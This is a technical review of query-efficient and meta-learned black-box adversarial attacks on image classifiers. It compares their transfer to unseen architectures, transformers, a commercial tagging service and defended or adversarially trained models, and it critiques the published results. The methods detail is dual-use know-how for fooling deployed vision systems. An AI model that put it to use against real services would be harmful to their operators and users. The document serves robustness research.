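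A real attacker may also achieve lower transfer rates than those published. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that these attacks often assume knowledge of the target's training data and number of classes, and find that this inflates the results. Qin and colleagues, for example, state that their attacker has the target's dataset.

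Sending no queries should make an attack harder to detect, because a monitor looking for long runs of nearly identical images would find none. None of these papers tests such a monitor, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The perturbation may also be more visible. With MGAA, the smallest change that caused an image to be misclassified averaged 4.3 of the 255 steps, but an attacker without feedback can't tell when a change is large enough, so the safest choice is to use the full budget of 16.

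## Targets with unseen architectures, datasets and classes

The success of learned attacks that send queries also depends on how similar the target is to the attacker's own networks. In most published tests, the target has a similar architecture, was trained on the same images and recognises the same classes. A real attacker may have none of these advantages.

### How unfamiliar the networks were

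The training networks and targets below are for the three methods whose training relies most on particular classifiers. MCG stands for Meta Conditional Generator.

| Method and dataset | Training networks | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack, CIFAR-10 | VGG13, VGG16, GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 |
| Meta Attack, Tiny ImageNet | VGG13, VGG16, ResNet-18 | VGG19, ResNet-34 |
| Simulator Attack, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, VGG-19, seven ResNets, PreResNet-110, two ResNeXt-29s, two DenseNets | PyramidNet-272, GDAS, WRN-28, WRN-40 |
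| Simulator Attack, Tiny ImageNet | Eight VGGs, five ResNets, DenseNet-161, DenseNet-169, DenseNet-201 | DenseNet-121, two ResNeXt-101s |
| MCG, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-PreAct-110, DenseNet-121, VGG-19, PyramidNet-110 |
| MCG, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, VGG-16, WRN-50, Inception-v3 |

In their supplement, Ma and colleagues describe Simulator Attack's targets as having "completely different architectures" from the training networks, which overstates the difference. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input through a shortcut called a skip connection. PyramidNet and the two WRNs (wide residual networks) are built this way, as are ten of the fourteen CIFAR training networks. The Simulator itself is a ResNet-34. GDAS is the only CIFAR target whose architecture doesn't clearly resemble that of any training network.

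On Tiny ImageNet, the description is wrong. The sixteen training networks include three deeper versions of the target DenseNet-121, and a ResNeXt is a ResNet whose blocks split their convolutions into parallel groups. Meta Attack's CIFAR-10 test is a better test of unseen architectures because its training networks include no residual networks.

The overlap seems to have made little difference to Simulator Attack. In untargeted L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, it used 37% fewer queries than Bandits on GDAS and 23% to 24% fewer on the three residual targets. If it depended on training with relatives of the target, its advantage over Bandits should have been smallest on GDAS. On Tiny ImageNet, it used 16% fewer queries on DenseNet-121 and 21% and 13% fewer on the two ResNeXts.

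Meta Attack does better on DenseNet-121 than on the ResNeXts, evidently because DenseNet-121 is easier to attack. When Ma and colleagues retrained it on the same sixteen Tiny ImageNet networks, it succeeded on 71% of images for DenseNet-121 but on only 34% and 36% for the ResNeXts. NES also succeeded more often on DenseNet-121 (74%) than on the ResNeXts (45% and 46%), and familiarity with training networks can't explain its results because it has no training phase.

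### Inception-v3, a harder case for the generator

Architecture had a clearer effect in MCG's ImageNet tests. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and MCG did worst against Inception-v3, which has no skip connections and runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel.

Accurate networks might be harder to fool in general, but Inception-v3 was also harder to fool than WRN-50, a wider version of the surrogate that is about as accurate (21.5% error, compared with 22.7% for Inception-v3). MCG's first guess fooled WRN-50 on 51.3% of images and Inception-v3 on 30.0%. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested both targets on images made by ordinary projected gradient descent on the surrogate, which fooled WRN-50 36.6% of the time and Inception-v3 15.7%.

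VGG-16 also lacks skip connections, yet it was the easiest target for MCG's first guess, at 71.3%, so their absence can't be the whole explanation. Image size may also have contributed, since Yin and colleagues resized the photographs to 224×224 pixels, while Inception-v3 normally takes 299×299.

The poorer first guesses reduce the savings in the query stage. With Square Attack, the generator cut the mean number of queries by 41% on Inception-v3 and by 56% to 70% on the other three targets. With NES, it cut the mean by 20% on Inception-v3 and by 41% to 62% on the others. With CG-Attack, the mean on Inception-v3 rose slightly, from 251 to 271, but the success rate also rose, from 94.1% to 97.0%. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the generator still lowered the mean.

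Yin and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by applying the Skip Gradient Method to their ResNet-50 surrogate. During backpropagation, this method gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections. With it, the first guess fooled Inception-v3 on 43.9% of images instead of 30.0%, and the mean number of queries with Square Attack fell from 124 to 88. On VGG-16, where the first guess already worked well, the gain was only five percentage points. The gradients used to train and adapt the generator therefore caused at least some of the difficulty with Inception-v3.

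### Swapping Meta Attack's training datasets

Du and colleagues tested a change of dataset by using the gradient predictor trained on CIFAR-10 to attack Tiny ImageNet classifiers, and the one trained on Tiny ImageNet to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier. This is possible because the predictor's convolutional layers work on images of any size and it outputs no class scores. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean L2 distortion and the mean number of queries.

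| Attack and target | Trained on the target's dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 94%, 0.34, 1,583 | 92%, 0.35, 1,765 |
| Untargeted, Tiny ImageNet VGG19 | 99%, 0.53, 3,278 | 99%, 0.56, 3,624 |
| Untargeted, Tiny ImageNet ResNet-34 | 99%, 0.53, 3,268 | 99%, 0.56, 3,540 |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 93%, 0.77, 3,667 | 92%, 0.74, 3,899 |
| Targeted, Tiny ImageNet VGG19 | 54%, 1.24, 11,498 | 55%, 1.37, 12,275 |
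| Targeted, Tiny ImageNet ResNet-34 | 54%, 1.21, 12,897 | 69%, 1.40, 13,435 |

Changing the dataset adds 4% to 11% to the number of queries. Du and colleagues report that, averaged over their datasets, the trained predictor needed about 30% fewer queries than one with random weights, so starting with random weights adds about 43%. Most of the benefit of training therefore remained after the change of dataset.

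The CIFAR-10 row is also a small test of architecture. The predictor trained on CIFAR-10 did slightly better than the one trained on Tiny ImageNet, even though its training included no residual networks and the other's included a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the target. Training on the target's dataset apparently helped more than training on its architecture, though the differences are small.

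The predictor may be learning about photographs in general, for instance that gradients tend to be large along edges and similar at neighbouring pixels. The layer sizes in the paper are consistent with this. Each output value depends on a patch of roughly 40×40 pixels, about two-fifths of a Tiny ImageNet image. The network can learn from such patches how classifiers respond to edges and textures, but a patch often doesn't contain the whole object.

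The swap can't show whether this knowledge is about images or about convolutional networks, though. Both training sets included a VGG13 and a VGG16, and every target was convolutional, so the predictor may have learned the typical gradients of small convolutional networks. The two datasets are also fairly similar, since both contain small colour photographs of objects and animals.

The jump from 54% to 69% in the last row is odd, because the same swap gained only one point on VGG19. With 1,000 test images, the jump is far too large to be sampling error. Larger changes to an image make an attack easier, but the swapped predictor made larger changes in both cases, so distortion alone doesn't explain the jump. Perhaps the predictor trained on Tiny ImageNet was more specialised for untargeted gradients and so harder to redirect towards a chosen class. Du and colleagues give no explanation, and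 they report only one result for each combination, so the jump could also come from a difference between two training runs.

A Simulator has one output per class, so it can't transfer to a dataset with a different number of classes. By contrast, Meta Square Attack's controllers were trained on CIFAR-10 and worked unchanged on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### New classes for the generator

In an open-set test, the surrogate and the target are trained on different images and share no classes. Yin and colleagues ran three such tests of MCG: from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, from five ImageNet classes to five others, and from ImageNet to ten classes of OpenImage, a separate photo collection. The table gives Square Attack's mean number of queries in untargeted attacks, first without the generator and then with it. Success rates were at least 99.5% throughout.

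| Target | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, five classes to five others | ImageNet to OpenImage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 103.8 → 47.9 | 288.1 → 220.1 | 292.1 → 230.7 |
| VGG-16 | 213.9 → 92.7 | 632.6 → 572.3 | 247.0 → 180.9 |
| WRN-50 | 178.1 → 83.1 | 272.5 → 220.3 | 156.9 → 93.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 121.2 → 75.6 | 207.1 → 175.8 | 178.9 → 123.9 |

The generator helps in every case tested, but less than it does on familiar classes. On CIFAR-100, it cuts queries by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, compared with more than five on CIFAR-10 itself. When transferred between groups of ImageNet classes, it saves only 10% to 24% of queries.

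With MCG, all six attacks had a median of one query on all four CIFAR-100 targets, but CG-Attack, whose generator had no meta-training, also had a median of one on each target without MCG. CIFAR-100 classifiers seem easy to fool at this budget, since plain Square Attack needed a median of only 15 to 24 queries. The two datasets are also closely related, as both come from the same collection of tiny web images.

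Changing the classes within ImageNet hurt the attack more than switching to a different dataset, OpenImage, probably because of how the surrogate was trained. For the split within ImageNet, the surrogate and its generator trained on the same few thousand photographs, from only five classes. For the OpenImage test, training drew on more of ImageNet. A surrogate that only has to distinguish five kinds of object may ignore most of the features other classifiers rely on. If so, an attacker facing unknown classes would do better with a surrogate trained on a wide range of images, even if none of them match the target's.

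In this split, the generator's benefit also depends on the attack that follows it. With SignHunter, another query attack, the generator raised the mean number of queries on ResNet-18 from 142 to 161 and lowered it by 3% to 7% on the other targets. NES gained more, with its success rate on ResNet-18 rising from 66.7% to 77.5%. An attack that is already efficient can need more queries when it starts from a poor guess, because it first has to undo part of the perturbation.

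Yin and colleagues don't explain how MCG handles the open-set setting, where the target's classes differ from the surrogate's. MCG adapts its generator to lower the margin loss on the surrogate, but a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 has no score for "orchid". MCG also fits the surrogate to the target's earlier outputs, but 10 probabilities can't be compared directly with 100. An attacker could replace the surrogate's last layer or use the surrogate's own top label as the class to attack, but the paper mentions neither. The omission matters because the results might come from adaptation to new classes, as Yin and colleagues conclude, or from a generator whose patterns work on many classifiers with little adaptation.

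### A commercial tagging service

Yin and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that tags photographs and gives a confidence score for each tag. It recognises more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object, and its training data are unknown. They used 100 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, with a limit of 500 queries for each.

A tagging service has no single correct label, so the attack had to remove all of the original photograph's top three tags. The loss was the largest score among the three. This goal is sensible because neighbouring tags are often near-synonyms, and replacing "dog" with "canine" would hardly fool the service. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per success.

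| Attack | Alone | With MCG |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 44%, 35.3 | 67%, 8.8 |
| CG-Attack | 74%, 33.5 | 81%, 21.4 |
| SimBA | 45%, 93.8 | 57%, 45.5 |
| SignHunter | 51%, 45.3 | 82%, 19.5 |
| Square Attack | 49%, 50.8 | 69%, 13.7 |
| Meta Attack | 16%, 230.1 | 61%, 101.4 |

With MCG, every attack had a median of one query, so SignHunter's first guess removed the three tags on at least 41 of the 100 photographs. If each failure is counted as 500 queries, Square Attack's average falls from about 280 to about 165 with MCG.

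A success rate measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The gain for CG-Attack is small enough to be sampling error, but the gains for SignHunter and Meta Attack are much too large for that.

The test shows that the generator can work on a classifier about which the attacker knows nothing. The test is not open-set in every respect, because Yin and colleagues adapted the generator using a ResNet-50 surrogate that had a score for each photograph's true class, since the photographs came from ImageNet. An attacker who wanted to alter a medical scan or a product photograph might have no such surrogate.

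### From convolutional networks to transformers

All the targets so far were convolutional networks, which process an image in small windows and combine the results. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others through a mechanism called attention. Most of the original tests of Meta Attack and Simulator Attack predate the wide use of vision transformers, and MCG's tests, published in 2023, didn't include any either.

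Direct evidence on transformers is scarce. In a 2026 paper, BMAT, a meta-trained transfer attack, succeeded about half as often on transformers as on ordinary convolutional networks. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the JAD attack, compares JAD with MCG. In that comparison, MCG had a VGG-16 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and up to 1,000 queries per image. Its targets were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (Swin-T, ViT-S and DeiT-B).

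The table averages the success rates of untargeted attacks over each group of three models, convolutional networks first and transformers second. The RayS and ADBA attacks use only the target's top label and need no surrogate. CDMA is an earlier attack that generates adversarial images with a diffusion model.

| Attack | Networks used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
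| RayS | None | 94% → 94% | 95% → 93% | 93% → 88% |
| ADBA | None | 86% → 39% | 72% → 72% | 86% → 82% |
| MCG | VGG-16 | 96% → 74% | 94% → 83% | 94% → 81% |
| CDMA | VGG-16 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 93% | n/a |
| JAD | VGG-16 and ViT-base | 99% → 95% | 98% → 95% | 99% → 96% |

MCG does worse on transformers on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it loses eleven points, while RayS and ADBA, which need no training, lose two and zero. Most of MCG's drop there therefore probably comes from its convolutional surrogate, not from transformers being harder to fool. The cause is less clear on CIFAR-10, where ADBA also does much worse on transformers.

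The drop is much steeper in targeted attacks. MCG's average success rate falls from 69% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and from 59% to 12% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it is low for both groups, at 13% and 4%, with a query limit a tenth of the one Yin and colleagues allowed.

MCG still transferred to the transformers to some extent. In the untargeted ImageNet attacks, its median was one query on all three, so its first guess worked on about a third of all images for DeiT-B and over 40% for the other two. Li and colleagues did not try MCG with a transformer as the surrogate, which would have shown whether the method itself has trouble with transformers or only needs the right network to train on. Their results may also contain a copying error, since MCG's success rate on Swin-T is 84.16% for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

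### JAD, a generator trained on both families

JAD trains on both convolutional networks and transformers. It has no inner and outer updates, so it is not a meta-learned attack, but it also aims to prepare for an unknown target. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the two kinds of network are sensitive to some of the same regions of an image, and that perturbations concentrated there should fool both.

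Training has three stages:

1. Attack a VGG-16 and a ViT-base with full access to their weights. This gives pairs of original and adversarial images.
2. For each image, compute a map of the regions that matter to each network. For the VGG-16, the map comes from gradients (a method called Grad-CAM), and for the ViT-base it comes from the attention between patches. Combine the two into a joint map.
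3. Train a latent diffusion model on the adversarial images. An encoder compresses each image into a code, training adds random noise to the code, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed.

With $A_C$ and $A_V$ for the maps from the convolutional network and the transformer, and $s_C$ and $s_V$ for their average intensities, the joint map is

$$A = \frac{s_C A_C + s_V A_V}{s_C + s_V}.$$

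The training loss adds terms to the usual error in predicting the noise. One increases the cosine similarity between the diffusion network's own attention and $A$. Another encourages overlap between $A$ and the network's noise-prediction errors, which Li and colleagues treat as the perturbation. A final term is meant to keep regions outside the joint map unchanged, but as published it compares the codes of two fixed training images, so it could not influence the network's weights.

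During an attack, the model works on the code of a new image, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. On ImageNet, JAD averaged 3 to 4 queries on the convolutional targets and 1 to 17 on the transformers, while MCG averaged 32 to 74 on the convolutional targets and 84 to 158 on the transformers. In targeted ImageNet attacks, JAD succeeded on about 94% of images for the convolutional networks but only 47% to 57% for the transformers, so training on a transformer did not remove the gap between the two architectures.

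These figures should be read with caution because the paper's text and pseudocode describe the attack differently. In the text, each step produces several candidate images (five by default), and the attacker queries the target with each one. The first step alone would then take five queries, but the reported averages are often below four. In the pseudocode, the attacker uses surrogates to guide the search and sends the target one image per round, which fits the low averages better.

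The perturbation limit is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues write that the adversarial images stay within 16/255, but their pseudocode applies the limit to the image's compressed code. A small change to that code can alter the decoded pixels by much more, and the encoder and decoder alter the image somewhat even without an attack. MCG and RayS limit every pixel value directly. If JAD makes larger changes, some of its advantage comes from the size of those changes and is unrelated to architecture.

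The attention maps also seem to matter less than the paper's argument suggests. CDMA has no attention maps and used only the VGG-16, yet its untargeted success rate on each CIFAR transformer was within about three percentage points of JAD's. JAD's lead was larger in targeted attacks, between 2 and 24 points. Li and colleagues also tried using attention maps to steer the perturbation during the attack. When the map came from a different family than the target, the attack sometimes succeeded less often than one without guidance, so they dropped this step. Such a map should have helped if the two families shared their most sensitive regions.

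A comparison of transfer attacks suggests that including a transformer in training matters more. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, JAD's images fooled the three transformers on 76% to 89% of attempts, compared with 56% to 75% for the best rival attack. JAD had an advantage because its generator had also learned from a ViT-base. When every attack used a ViT-base surrogate, JAD averaged 92.9% on the transformers, slightly below the 93.7% for ATT, an attack designed for transformers.

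Some of these comparisons may also rest on very few images. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, JAD's success rates on individual targets include 86.84%, 89.47%, 92.11% and 97.37%. These equal 33, 34, 35 and 37 out of 38, so a single image would change the rate by about 2.6 percentage points.

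## Targets that were defended or adversarially trained

Learned attackers have been fairly successful against defences that alter the incoming image, but much less so against defences that change how the classifier is trained, especially adversarial training.

### What each defence changes

ComDefend and Feature Distillation clean the image before classification. ComDefend uses a neural network that compresses the image and rebuilds it, and Feature Distillation uses a form of JPEG compression designed for neural networks. Ordinary JPEG compression can also be used this way. Compression rounds numbers off, so it can erase a very small alteration. An attacker who compares two nearly identical images may then get identical scores and estimate a slope of zero, even where the classifier's own slope is steep.

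Small Noise Defense adds fresh random noise to every query, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. If the noise gives the loss a standard deviation of $s$, a finite difference between two points $2h$ apart has an error of about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt2\,h}.$$

With $s = 0.01$, the error is 0.07 for $h = 0.1$ and 0.7 for $h = 0.01$. Small probes suffer most here too.

Prototype conformity loss (PCL) pushes the internal features of different classes far apart during training. This may make the gaps between the network's logits differ from those in ordinary networks, which would make the logits harder for a Simulator to predict.

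Adversarial training teaches the classifier on the worst alterations that an attack with full access can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|v\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+v),y\big).$$

The resulting network $f_\theta$ has a smoother loss, so small changes to the image change its scores less. Its gradients also point in different directions from those of an ordinary network, so a gradient predictor, simulator or generator trained on ordinary networks has learned the wrong directions for attacking it.

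### Simulator Attack and Meta Attack

The defended targets in Ma and colleagues' tests are all built on a ResNet-50. They retrained the Simulator without data from ResNets so that the architecture would be unfamiliar to it, which removed at least half of its CIFAR training networks. None of the training networks they list was adversarially trained.

The attacks were untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

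| Dataset and defence | Bandits | Simulator Attack | Meta Attack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ComDefend | 44.7%, 786 | 54.9%, 433 | 26.8%, 2,468 | 60.4%, 1,130 |
| CIFAR-10, Feature Distillation | 55.2%, 832 | 60.8%, 391 | 38.4%, 2,662 | 54.5%, 1,474 |
| CIFAR-10, PCL | 84.0%, 776 | 78.2%, 641 | 77.7%, 1,756 | 65.0%, 728 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 34.8%, 1,941 | 32.3%, 1,529 | 18.4%, 1,894 | 16.8%, 858 |
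| CIFAR-100, ComDefend | 54.1%, 786 | 72.9%, 330 | 20.8%, 2,084 | 78.1%, 892 |
| CIFAR-100, Feature Distillation | 72.5%, 584 | 80.7%, 250 | 59.0%, 2,165 | 77.6%, 1,071 |
| CIFAR-100, PCL | 97.0%, 321 | 93.1%, 233 | 93.0%, 1,122 | 87.9%, 429 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 44.9%, 1,609 | 35.6%, 1,318 | 27.0%, 1,863 | 23.1%, 865 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ComDefend | 39.6%, 893 | 43.0%, 377 | 4.5%, 1,877 | 69.5%, 1,775 |
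| Tiny ImageNet, Feature Distillation | 12.5%, 1,272 | 21.3%, 746 | 3.7%, 4,187 | 33.3%, 2,908 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PCL | 95.8%, 909 | 84.2%, 586 | 75.8%, 2,585 | 73.1%, 863 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 49.0%, 1,855 | 42.5%, 1,631 | 20.1%, 3,413 | 23.7%, 945 |

Simulator Attack succeeds more often than Bandits in all six tests against input cleaning and less often in all six tests against PCL and adversarial training. A target that cleans its inputs still has an ordinary classifier behind the filter, much like the networks the Simulator was trained on, which may explain the attack's advantage there. The Simulator may even be more useful than the target for estimating gradients. When the filter erases the difference between two paired queries, Bandits gets no gradient information from them, whereas the Simulator has no filter and still returns a difference. Ma and colleagues did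 not test this explanation.

Against ComDefend, Simulator Attack uses the fewest queries per success and clearly beats Bandits, but NES succeeds more often on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, NES succeeds on 60.4% of images and P-RGF on 62.8%, against 54.9% for Simulator Attack. On Tiny ImageNet, NES leads Simulator Attack by 26 percentage points. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES averages about 4,640 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and Simulator Attack about 4,750. "Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks" concludes that Simulator Attack performs best of all the methods in breaking ComDefend, but this holds only for an attacker who doesn't mind failures.

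Meta Attack has the lowest success rate of any method against the two input-cleaning defenses, ComDefend and Feature Distillation, on every dataset. It estimates gradients by finite differences, changing one coordinate at a time, and a compressor can easily remove a change to a single pixel value. Against adversarial training it does no worse than NES overall, succeeding slightly more often on the CIFAR datasets and slightly less often on Tiny ImageNet. Its low success rate against input cleaning therefore probably comes from the finite differences rather than from its trained network.

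### When a lower query count means a weaker attack

Ma and colleagues say that Simulator Attack uses fewer queries than Bandits against adversarially trained models, with a comparable success rate. Its mean query count is 12% to 21% lower, but its success rate is also lower on all three datasets. With 1,000 images, the 2.5-point gap in success rate on CIFAR-10 could be chance. The gaps of 9.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 points on Tiny ImageNet are too large to be chance.

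Simulator Attack could have a lower average query count than Bandits only because it fails on harder images that Bandits fools. On CIFAR-10, Bandits fooled 348 images and Simulator Attack 323. Suppose Bandits fooled the same 323 at the same average of 1,529 queries, plus 25 harder ones. Its overall mean would be 1,941 if those 25 took about 7,260 queries each, which is within the query limit. The same calculation gives about 2,720 queries for each of the 93 extra images on CIFAR-100 and 3,320 for each of the 65 on Tiny ImageNet.

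Counting each failure as 10,000 queries removes this distortion, and Bandits then comes out ahead:

| Adversarially trained target | Bandits | Simulator Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7,195 | 7,264 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,232 | 6,909 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,009 | 6,443 |

The same correction also moves Bandits ahead of Simulator Attack on PCL. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, Bandits averages about 1,290 queries and Simulator Attack about 2,070. Simulator Attack remains ahead against both forms of input cleaning.

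### The Meta Conditional Generator against compression and noise

Yin and colleagues tested MCG on four defended ImageNet classifiers. Two are WRN-50s, one defended by JPEG compression and the other by added noise. The other two are ResNet-50s trained with "fast" and "free" adversarial training, variants that take less compute than the standard method. The attacks were untargeted, with the same budget of 0.05 and limit of 10,000 queries as in the undefended tests. Each cell gives the success rate and mean queries, first without MCG and then with it.

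| Attack | JPEG compression | Added noise | Fast adversarial training | Free adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2%, 5,682 → 98.9%, 1,412 | 76.6%, 3,880 → 81.7%, 1,796 | 23.5%, 7,502 → 23.5%, 2,415 | 15.7%, 7,189 → 22.4%, 2,104 |
| CG-Attack | 39.0%, 2,228 → 91.7%, 181 | 79.8%, 541 → 79.8%, 332 | 58.5%, 1,790 → 64.3%, 1,634 | 61.3%, 2,374 → 64.7%, 2,305 |
| SimBA | 14.3%, 4,688 → 67.1%, 544 | 10.5%, 608 → 60.4%, 498 | 45.5%, 703 → 45.5%, 634 | 52.7%, 793 → 52.7%, 822 |
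| SignHunter | 100%, 121 → 100%, 70 | 89.4%, 133 → 89.1%, 66 | 89.4%, 1,102 → 89.4%, 1,084 | 88.2%, 931 → 86.5%, 1,058 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 141 → 100%, 58 | 88.9%, 1,488 → 90.7%, 307 | 92.4%, 941 → 92.4%, 865 | 91.4%, 871 → 91.4%, 725 |
| Meta Attack | 8.0%, 3,516 → 50.9%, 117 | 11.7%, 2,449 → 53.1%, 536 | 53.8%, 4,832 → 55.7%, 4,120 | 55.3%, 4,615 → 56.3%, 3,580 |

JPEG compression greatly weakens attacks that rely on small probes but does little against larger changes to the image. On WRN-50, it cuts the success rate of NES from 96.5% to 13.2% and that of Meta Attack from 87.4% to 8.0%. Square Attack, which always changes pixel values by the full budget, needs 141 queries with compression and 136 without it.

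The generator avoids this problem because it starts with a full-sized perturbation. With MCG, every attack's median query count against JPEG compression is one. Meta Attack's own steps seem to add little, since its 50.9% success rate with MCG is close to the 50.1% that the generator achieves alone on an undefended WRN-50, without feedback from the target. The full-sized start is a harder explanation to apply to CG-Attack's improvement from 39.0% to 91.7%, because CG-Attack already samples full-sized perturbations without MCG. Its original distribution may have produced patterns that compression weakens.

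Square Attack keeps or undoes each square after a single comparison, so noise can make it keep a square that hurts the attack or undo one that helps. Its mean query count rises to 1,488 with noise. A good first guess avoids many of these comparisons, which is consistent with the mean falling to 307 when MCG is added.

Little of the generator's benefit remains against adversarially trained targets. Square Attack has the same success rate with or without the generator, and its mean query count for successful attacks falls by 8% on one target and 17% on the other. Counting failures as 10,000 queries reduces those savings to about 4% and 8%. SignHunter does slightly worse with the generator on the "free" target. NES gains most, needing far fewer queries per success, but it still fails on more than three-quarters of the images.

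### Have the decision boundaries moved?

Yin and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes the target's decision boundaries differ more from those of an ordinary model, which limits what can transfer between the two. Their experiment supports this more strongly than they note. MCG's surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50, and both adversarially trained targets are ResNet-50s that recognise the same ImageNet classes. Yet the generator helps much less against them than against an undefended Inception-v3, whose architecture is quite different from the surrogate's, so the difference in training evidently matters more than the difference in architecture.

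Ma and colleagues' results also allow a comparison of RGF with P-RGF, which adds a surrogate's gradient, so any difference between their success rates should show how much the surrogate helps. The surrogates were ordinary ResNets, so P-RGF had access to a model related to the targets, which the retrained Simulator did not. Each cell gives RGF's success rate and then P-RGF's.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
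|---|---|---|---|
| ComDefend | 48.7% → 62.8% | 50.2% → 54.2% | 31.3% → 37.3% |
| Feature Distillation | 44.4% → 65.8% | 62.0% → 73.4% | 9.1% → 25.9% |
| PCL | 82.6% → 80.4% | 95.5% → 96.1% | 91.8% → 91.8% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% → 22.4% | 29.2% → 28.8% | 34.7% → 34.4% |

An ordinary surrogate helps against every cleaned target, but it makes no measurable difference against any adversarially trained one and doesn't consistently reduce the query count there. This is the expected result if the surrogate's gradient is almost unrelated to the target's. On a CIFAR image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.02 is only about as useful as one random direction.

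Misplaced boundaries explain why prior training stops helping, but not why all the attacks do so much worse. Bandits uses no surrogate, yet its success rate on CIFAR-10 falls from at least 99.4% against the undefended targets to 34.8% against the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also makes the classifier more resistant to alterations however they are found, even by an attacker who has its weights. For some images, no alteration within the budget fools the classifier, so every attack fails on them.

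### Recent robust models

The adversarially trained networks in these tests are old, and Yin and colleagues' budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, is large. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on stronger defences from the RobustBench collection, using 5,000 ImageNet images and RobustBench's usual budget of 4/255. It did not include Meta Attack, Simulator Attack or MCG, but it did include TREMBA, which searches a generator's short code. TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. Quadrupling the number of search steps raised the 3.6% only to 5.2%.

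A larger perturbation budget helps more. At 16/255, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of images against the robust ResNet-50, and on 37.8% with twice as many queries, both far below its 99.8% on the ordinary network. MCG's tests used a budget much closer to 16/255 than to 4/255, so its success rates against adversarially trained models are weak evidence of how it would do under the RobustBench rules.

Djilani and colleagues then ran the attacks with robust surrogates. One attack, BASES, builds adversarial images on several surrogates and uses the target's responses to adjust each surrogate's weight. The last two columns of the table give success rates with ordinary and robust surrogates, in that order. AutoAttack has full access to the target, while Square Attack uses no surrogate and can make up to 1,000 queries.

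| Robust target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 2.4% → 12.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 1.2% → 12.0% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% → 4.4% | 1.3% → 12.6% |

ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and Swin-L, a large transformer, were adversarially trained with extensive pre-training and data augmentation. Square Attack succeeded about half as often on them as on a robust ResNet-50. Size alone made little difference. Square Attack's success rates on the smaller ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were 8.9% and 8.7%.

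Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate, beats every attack with ordinary surrogates on these targets by a wide margin. Robust surrogates narrow the gap for TREMBA and let BASES overtake Square Attack on the two strongest targets. They help even when their architecture differs from the target's. The success rate of MI-FGSM, a simple transfer attack with momentum, rose from 0.5% to 8.9% on the Swin-L transformer when a robust convolutional network replaced an ordinary one as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets align more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. They note that Zheng and colleagues had seen the same benefit from matched training in their benchmark.

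The mismatch also lowers success rates when the surrogates are robust and the target is not. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates cut TREMBA's success rate from 89.6% to 67.5% and BASES's from 81.1% to 17.9%.

One defended target combines a robust network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeds on 25.5% of images against this target, slightly fewer than against Swin-L alone. BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeds on 4.8%, nearly four times its rate against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attribute the higher BASES rate to the ordinary network, whose weaknesses resemble those of the surrogates.

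Attackers without a useful surrogate may need a very large number of queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a gradient-free attack on a robust MNIST classifier with a total budget of a million queries, the same as for an earlier attack that restarted Square Attack 50 times. The paper reports that longer runs often turned failures into successes. The test used handwritten digits and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.3, so the number of queries needed for photographs could be quite different.

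### Training the attacker on robust models

An obvious remedy is to meta-train on robust networks, as Yatsura and colleagues did for Meta Square Attack's search rule. The papers on Meta Attack, Simulator Attack and MCG don't do this for their gradient predictor, simulator and generator. The closest attempt is TREMBA with robust surrogates, which has no meta-training. Using robust surrogates improved its results on robust targets by 2 to 7 percentage points, but it still performed much worse than Square Attack.

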